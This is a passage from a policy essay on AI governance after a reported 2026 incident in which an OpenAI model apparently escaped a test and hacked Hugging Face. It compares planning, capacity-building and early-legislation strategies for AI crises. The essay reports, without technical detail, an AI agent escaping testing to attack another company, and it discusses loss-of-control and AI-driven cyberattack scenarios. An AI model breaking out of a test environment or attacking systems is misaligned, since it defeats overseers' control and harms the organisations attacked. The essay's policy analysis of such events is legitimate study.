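Critics also suspected the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, argued that an expensive race for the largest models might not appeal to investors. Huang suggested that the alarm about AI and cyberattacks was also a sales pitch. Hsiao (2026), in *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs*, noted that Huang supplies the chips these companies buy, so he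 has at least as clear an interest in the opposite policy.

Some critics of the staff letter asked why the companies wanted Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. OpenAI's two pauses are a partial answer, because they presumably cost it something. But they weren't a lasting commitment, since the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. The companies' motives don't show whether a slowdown would reduce risk, but they are a good reason for Karpf's main demand, that the industry not be left to regulate itself.

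### How well Kingdon's account fits

Much of this happened as Kingdon would have expected. The proposals were older than the incident that drew attention to them, and hardly anyone in power designed a remedy from scratch. People also attached very different remedies to the same incident. Sanders wanted a ban on superintelligent AI, Amodei wanted evaluators and a slower pace, and Lehane wanted national standards.

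The framework also helps explain why California acted and Congress did not. California's legislature had passed its bills and the governor was willing to sign them. Congress had a problem to address and several drafts to work from, but the president opposed binding rules and Congress had a long record of failing to regulate technology. For example, it had done little with the AI recommendations that a bipartisan Senate group published in 2024.

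But no one offered this explanation in July, which makes it less convincing. Friedman's stronger claim, that preparation decides which ideas win, has even less support. Advocates had been developing national requirements since 2023, but those made little progress. Amodei's June proposals didn't include embedded evaluators, yet when he later suggested them, two leading companies promised the same day to accept them. A proposal's progress seems to have depended more on whose consent it needed than on how long people had worked on it.

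It is harder to say how much the incident itself caused. The best evidence is what people were doing before 21 July and the reasons they gave afterwards:

| Development | What was under way before the disclosure | What the incident probably added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois's audit law | Governor had signed it | Nothing |
| California's laws on assessors and auditors | An expert panel had recommended independent assessments | Perhaps some votes, and an easier signature |
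| Senate inquiries | No similar inquiry into OpenAI's tests | Most of the reason, along with Coxon's resignation |
| OpenAI's first training pause | No announced plan to pause | Nearly all of the reason |
| OpenAI's support for more bills | It had supported earlier state laws | Unclear, since Lehane credited new capabilities |
| Amodei's call for a slower pace | He wanted mandatory tests and a power to block releases | One of the two reasons he gave |
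| White House accord and task force | A voluntary federal scheme, and restrictions on models in June | Probably urgency, but the evidence is thin |

The incidents probably had a modest effect on California's AI laws. Legislators normally have to introduce bills by February, and Governor Newsom had signed SB 53 in September 2025 without any comparable incident. He would probably have received the audit bills in September 2026 even without the incident at Hugging Face. It is less certain that he would have signed them, because he had vetoed a broader AI bill in 2024.

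The incident's effect on companies is clearer, but it is hard to separate from the effect of the rapid progress that Amodei and Lehane both mentioned. More capable models were alarming in themselves and also more likely to escape from a test, and nobody can observe how companies would have reacted to the same progress without the incident.

Sponsors will have to reintroduce any federal bill that Congress has not passed by early January. After Democrats won both houses in November, Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. If a law passes in 2027, its supporters will probably cite the Hugging Face incident, but the election will explain its passage at least as well.

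## Three ways to prepare for a crisis

The Hugging Face incident hurt nobody, but many people who work on AI policy expect something worse. They disagree about how to use the time before it. Some would write detailed plans and bills in advance. Others would build up the government's expertise and leave detailed rules until the dangers are clearer. A third group would pass whatever laws it can now, because a crisis that builds support for them may never come. An organisation can do some of each, but staff and money are limited.

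### Write the plan beforehand

Advocates of detailed planning sometimes say they are preparing for a "February 2020" moment, when an issue that few people follow suddenly becomes the most important in the world, as covid did. They expect officials to have no time to think by then. Their advice is that every AI policy organisation should pick the one to three crises it considers most likely, write a checklist for each, and update it twice a year. A good checklist would settle:

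- who drafts the public explanation and who briefs which officials
- which outside experts will vouch for it
- which policy to ask for first
- which bad responses to argue against, such as a hasty ban on freely downloadable models
- which people to call in other countries

Writing the list also shows what is missing. An organisation that plans to phone a committee's senior staff in the first hour needs to know them already.

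The blogger gabsherm argues in *The Pre-Positioning Problem* that AI policy has enough proposals but too few people in government who have read them. The post advises keeping proposals short enough to anchor a negotiation and circulating them among legislative staff years ahead. In an example from computer security, a US commission published more than 80 recommendations nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public in 2020, and Congress drew on them for a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. But gabsherm concedes that in every example, the text that was adopted came from inside the government. The examples are also all successes, so they can't show how often prepared texts fail.

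There may be more time to respond to a crisis than the checklists allow, at least when nobody has died. Some planners believe that the first 72 hours determine how people understand an event, but in 2026 much of the political reaction came seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the hack on 21 July.

Governments make such plans too. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

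The main objection is that a detailed plan may be for the wrong event. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the planners had not anticipated a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, use this case to argue that governments should stop preparing for the likeliest crisis and ask what they would need to be able to do in many different ones. Their method has four steps:

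1. Collect varied scenarios. The paper covers loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks, and varies three yes-or-no features within each, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations. For cyberattacks, the features are whether someone intended the harm, whether only a few actors have the capability, and whether the AI acted without human approval.
2. List what a government might have to do, as an action and a target, such as "contain" and "deployed models".
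3. Rate each capability in each scenario. Raters judge whether it would help, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, whether anything could replace it, how effective it would be, and how much harm it would do to others.
4. Choose a rule for setting priorities. A "no-regret" rule favours capabilities that help in many scenarios without severe side effects. A stricter rule counts only the scenarios in which a capability would change the outcome.

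The choice of ranking rule can matter a lot. In the pilot, mobilising institutions ranked near the top under most rules, but it was decisive in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing deployed models. The pilot also found that governments could improvise more in a cyberattack than in a loss of control. When each capability was paired with each loss-of-control scenario, the government would need the capability and be unable to improvise it in 62% of pairings, compared with 36% for cyberattacks.

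These numbers are only illustrative, because the team rated just 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice. The most practical advice, which hardly depends on them, is to choose a lead agency for each type of crisis now and check that its contacts at AI companies and foreign regulators would take part in a response.

Planning for a range of events answers the objection well, but somebody still has to choose the range. American planners in the 2000s based a national list of capabilities on 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues note that this set continued to shape the list long after the threats had changed.

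### Build capacity and postpone the details

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI doubt that anyone can predict the right rules. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and spend heavily on being able to regulate well later. They start from four assumptions:

- AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, perhaps within ten years.
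- Nobody knows what its dangers will be or how best to handle them.
- A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.
- Building the capacity for that oversight takes years.

The first proposed measures concern information. Companies would report safety results to the government, auditors would check those results, and the law would protect employees who reveal serious risks. Agencies would hire more technical experts and keep a reserve of outside specialists for emergencies. They would also define which models count as "frontier", so that the definition could change without a new statute.

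The proposal is "radical" because of how much its proponents would spend. They argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being useless, a 5% chance of some benefit would justify its cost a thousand times over. For a $1 billion programme, the benefit would have to be $20 trillion, since 5% of that is $1 trillion. Transformative AI could plausibly have stakes that large. But a 5% chance of doing some good is worth much less than a 5% chance of securing the whole $20 trillion, so the argument supports generous budgets better than almost unlimited ones.

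Critics worry about what officials would do with the new capacity. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that this capacity "can be used for bad ends", especially if the government can closely monitor a technology that people rely on every day. Winter and Bullock, who take this concern seriously, describe a dispute in which the US Department of War appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. They also note that officials might need the same powers in a real emergency.

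Their answer is to leave wider emergency powers out of the proposal and rely on oversight by elected officials, including the White House. Bullock (2026) admits that this can't rule out abuse. White House oversight is no protection if the White House is responsible for the abuse. A reader of Bullock's article added that the Supreme Court had just ruled that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, which makes it harder to build an expert regulator that lasts from one administration to the next.

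The opposite worry is that nobody will use the capacity. An agency can know that a model is dangerous and still lack the authority or political support to stop its release. Winter and Bullock suggest that regulators could adopt "if-then" rules, which apply only after a specified trigger. This would work if people could agree on the trigger and tell when a model had reached it. Mengesha and colleagues point out that AI companies' own thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders have no reliable way to check them.

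### Act now and don't count on a shock

The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, compares people who are waiting for an AI crisis to the French defence establishment of the 1930s. Germany's aggression was a loud wake-up call, and France responded by intensifying work on the Maginot Line, a chain of border fortifications suited to an attack like those of the First World War. In 1940 German motorised forces went around it through the Ardennes. Leicht gives several reasons why an AI shock might be equally useless:

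- Safeguards may prevent small harms, so that the first visible one is a catastrophe.
- Near misses seldom make headlines.
- Job losses may build up too slowly for any one month to alarm people.
- Investigators may discover AI's role in an attack only after the public has lost interest.
- The first big scandal may concern something less important, such as a deepfake, and set everyone's positions before a more serious event.

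Leicht concludes that anyone trying to shape AI's effects "might not get a better policy window than today". That is a reason to pass what one can now, though Leicht mainly recommends building alliances with groups such as trade unions and getting better at tracing harm to AI. In another essay, *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht expects most detailed rules for superintelligence written today to miss the point. A law passed now could protect against the wrong danger, as the Maginot Line did.

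Some campaigners for a pause in AI development add that an event serves as a warning only to people who already understand the danger. They imagine an AI system that manages intensive-care machines and kills several thousand patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, and by the time investigators find the cause, the public has lost interest. A near miss is even easier to dismiss, because a sceptic can say that nothing terrible happened. The campaigners therefore want to persuade people of the danger now, so that they will recognise such an event as a warning.

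The Hugging Face incident is some evidence against both arguments. Although it was close to a near miss, it made national news, and the mainstream press called it a warning shot within a day. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the hack was new, and asks why this one had such an effect. Earlier warnings may partly explain it. Hendrix (2026), in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, quotes the first statement from Hugging Face, in which the company compared the attack to a scenario "the industry has been forecasting". Fortune also reported that researchers had been warning about such events for years. People may need to have heard of a danger to recognise it, but they don't have to be convinced of it beforehand.

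The strongest objection to acting now is that early laws may be too weak or soon out of date. Winter and Bullock say the $100 million cost threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047 would have been more or less obsolete within months, when DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run for that model's base had apparently cost under $6 million. Winter and Bullock also cite a 1992 American law on home audio recording that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. The laws that did pass had gaps too, since none required OpenAI to disclose the July hack. A week after the disclosure, Helen Toner (2026), who directs Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the incident evidence of a "huge blind spot in AI policy".

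Supporters of early laws can reply that legislators find it easier to amend a law than to start from nothing, as Illinois showed when it added audits to California's template. This is a good reply if legislators return to the subject, but a weak law can let them feel that they have already dealt with it.

### One cyberattack, three kinds of preparation

Suppose that malicious software disables hospitals and payment systems in a dozen countries. It spreads so quickly that investigators suspect an AI agent, but they can't tell whether it used an American company's model or a freely downloadable Chinese one. Washington blames a foreign government, which denies it. If the preparations went well, each approach might have the following ready:

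| Approach | First day | After a month | After a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detailed plans | A lead agency, contacts at AI and cloud companies, and a draft statement that admits what nobody knows yet | A short bill that legislative staff have already read, and a draft agreement on sharing evidence between countries | A new law or a failed bill, and a plan revised to fit what happened |
| General capacity | Government experts who know the leading models, and secure channels to their developers | Tests of which models could have carried out the attack, and several options for responding | Rules aimed at the confirmed cause, if politicians still want them |
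| Laws passed now | Published safety frameworks, and a duty on developers to report the gravest incidents | Reports from any developer that recognises its own model, and inquiries into broken commitments | Amendments to close the gaps that the attack exposed |

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 shows what the first day of a crisis can look like. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, the British think tank Chatham House (2026) recounts that the ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, including computers at over a third of England's hospital trusts. By the evening, a security researcher had stopped the spread by buying a domain name. Improvisation worked fairly well, as the pilot study would suggest for a cyberattack. But some trusts shut down their own systems because no central advice had reached them in time, and a contact list could have helped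 with that.

A month later, the main difficulty would be attribution. Suppose investigators are 80% sure an AI agent carried out the attack. If it did, they are 70% sure which model it used, and if they have the right model, they are 60% sure who directed it. The whole account then has a 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 34%, chance of being correct. A bill that depends on all three findings would be easy to challenge, but lawmakers could require hospitals to fix known weaknesses without relying on any of them. General capacity would be most useful at this stage, because government experts could test the suspected models themselves. Reporting laws would help less, since a developer may not know that someone has misused its model, and usually can't monitor one that people have downloaded.

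In July 2026 this information came from OpenAI, the company responsible. Hugging Face said on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, but it had not identified whose agent it was. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 25*, points out that OpenAI could have stayed silent and left the attack looking like the work of an unknown intruder. A criminal group or a hostile government would have strong reasons to stay silent.

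The most likely result after a year is better computer security and little change in AI policy. Leicht expects politicians to treat such an attack as an ordinary hack. WannaCry led Britain to reorganise its response to cyberattacks but produced almost no international rules, because no institution had the authority or a prepared procedure. Chatham House also thinks that crises whose origins are disputed are among the least likely to produce lasting cooperation, and cites covid as an example. It recommends drafting treaties in advance, but doing so can't establish who was responsible. All three approaches would therefore benefit from better forensic work on AI attacks. The United States had a Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate major hacks, but gabsherm reports that the country has lost it, along with other advisory bodies.

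### Whether warnings speed up a race

To prepare for dangerous AI, people have to tell governments and investors how powerful it may become, which may lead some of them to decide to build it first.

The best evidence for this risk comes from the history of the AI companies. DeepMind's founders met an early investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference organised by the institute that later became MIRI. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder and one of the first people to warn about AI, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He added that Yudkowsky had played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly taunting an opponent, but he knew how the company began.

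Warnings have also attracted interest in other dangerous technologies. In a 1999 memo on chemical and biological weapons, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote that his side had noticed them only "when the enemy drew our attention to them". Leicht lists older cases, from Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 to the Manhattan Project, in which fear of a rival's expected technology encouraged escalation. Fear of a rival differs from fear of an accident because building faster can seem like a way to counter a rival but doesn't make a machine easier to control. Warnings about AI often combine the two fears. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, warned about both China and the dangers of superintelligence, and called for a government-run "AGI Manhattan Project".

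Other warnings had no such effect. Scientists observed the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments, and Drexler's warnings about self-replicating machines did not start a race to build them. Some of the people who warned against mirror bacteria in 2024 had been working towards a mirror organism themselves. None of these technologies offered a product that rivals could soon sell or use as a weapon. AI companies have products, which probably explain far more of today's race than any warning does. Chatham House cites an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026, and companies investing that much can base their decisions on sales.

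The July incident did not visibly speed up development either, and OpenAI paused its most advanced training afterwards. But when a company calls its own accident "unprecedented", it also advertises its model's capabilities to customers and generals. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) argues that self-serving hype about the hack pushes regulators towards the wrong fixes.

General warnings about AI probably sped up its development most before about 2016, when few investors took human-level AI seriously and persuading one could lead to a new company. By 2026 these warnings contained little that was new to governments. Specific information is riskier. Mengesha and colleagues reduce the risk by listing what governments must be able to do instead of how an attacker would proceed, and they think adversaries could work out most of the gaps in those abilities anyway. Test results are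 harder to make safe, because a report that a model can break into a power grid is useful both to a regulator and to anyone who wants such a weapon.
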